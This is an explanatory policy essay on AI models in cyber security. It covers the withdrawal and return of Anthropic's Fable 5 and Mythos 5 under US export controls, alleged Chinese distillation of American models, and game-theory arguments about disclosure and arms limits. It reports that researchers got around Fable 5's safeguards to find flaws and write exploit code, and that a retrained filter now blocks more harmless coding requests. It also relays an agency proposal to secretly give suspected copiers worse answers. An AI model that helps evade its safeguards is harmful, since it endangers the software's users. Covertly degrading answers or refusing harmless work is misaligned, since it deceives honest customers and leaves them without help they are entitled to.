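A US Commerce Department order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check which users were foreign nationals.

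The administration said Anthropic hadn't taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order withheld a capability that a Chinese company already offered.

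On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so its return depended more on who could use it.

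Axios reported that losing the models had held back allies' cyber capabilities. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. An ally that could suddenly lose access has good reason to also keep an open-weight model, even a Chinese one, because nobody can switch it off.

### Training on a rival's answers

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies used fraudulent accounts and sent requests through intermediaries to hide the requests' origin. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly used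 18 American models, including Fable 5.

The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying the government ordered it. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is also common in legitimate work, and CyberScoop notes that American developers face lawsuits over their own training data.

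Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how good the Chinese models would be without answers copied from American ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that copied abilities might not last as developers got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If developers stopped the copying, Chinese models should fall further behind to the extent that they had depended on it.

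The agencies also suggested giving suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an honest customer under suspicion would have no way to know this was happening. A security team that received worse answers could leave a flaw unrepaired.

China could also restrict its own companies' models. If it discouraged them from publishing their best ones, attackers would lose a source of free tools, but so would defenders who can't get American models.

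### Keeping a model from rivals but not from allies

A government that restricts a model makes it harder for rivals to copy, but also keeps it from allied defenders. The allies gain only if the restrictions delay copying by more than they delay the allies' access. Suppose that without restrictions, allies would get a new model at once and attackers would get an open-weight equivalent five months later. If restrictions delay the copy by two months and the allies by three, the allies have four months to repair their software instead of five.

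American companies with immediate access would have seven months in this example. The restriction could therefore seem worthwhile to the US government while making an ally less safe.

David Slater of the security company Armadin doubts that export controls do much to weaken attackers who can use open-weight models. In the CyberScoop podcast *A builder’s view of the AI arms race*, he also argues that a small group of defenders with access to the best models can't protect the hundreds of thousands of organisations that lack access. Armadin builds its products on frontier models, so it benefits from wide access.

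Selling scans, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, avoids part of the problem. An ally gets the repairs but can't query the model freely enough to copy it easily. But the ally has to trust an American company with its code, and the American government could still stop the service.

### No exchange to regulate

A financial regulator can require batch auctions at an exchange and punish any firm that breaks the rules. Every firm on the exchange faces the same delay, so none falls behind the others by obeying.

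No authority has that power over cyber attacks between countries. An attacker doesn't need permission to attack and can hide its identity. The United States can order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it can't order Moonshot to do so, and China likewise can't order American companies to withdraw theirs. National export controls therefore restrict one side's companies without guaranteeing that the other side will show restraint.

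### What could slow the race

Governments could disclose the software flaws they find so that developers can fix them. Disclosure protects everyone who uses the software, including rivals, but the government loses a possible weapon. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's Natanz nuclear facility with Stuxnet, a program that used four previously unknown Windows flaws. Those flaws would have been useless there if Microsoft had already fixed them and Iran had installed the fixes.

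In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, disclosing flaws becomes more attractive as governments get better at finding them. If two governments have each found 20 of 100 flaws, one that discloses all of its own loses the use of those 20 and deprives its rival of about four. If each has found 80, disclosure deprives the rival of about 64. Governments therefore have the least military reason to disclose when they are bad at finding flaws, though disclosure also helps protect their own hospitals and banks. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse through which American agencies share information about flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

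Governments could also agree to limit their AI or how they use it. In Richardson's model, arms cuts don't last if both sides still have grievances, but with enough goodwill, cuts can bring arms below the level at which the two sides escalate. For a limit to work, each side would have to check that the other was keeping to it. Inspectors could monitor large data centres, which need a lot of electricity, but a data centre's size doesn't reveal whether its models are repairing software or attacking it. Annual inspections would also be too slow, because a cheating country's lead might last only 4 to 7 months.

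Agreeing on how to measure danger might be an easier first step. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. Each workaround is rated on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on added ability, and a government using the scale might not have withdrawn the model.

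Better defence could reduce what an attacker could gain, and so give other countries less reason to react. But the benefit may not rise steadily as defence improves. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and any war is large. When attackers have a larger advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly.

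That model is about war, and much cyber activity is spying or theft. If it also applies to cyber activity, improving defence from a very weak position could at first make countries spend more on the race. They would spend less only after defenders had gained a clear advantage, and to do that defenders would need to repair flaws about as quickly as their AI models find them.
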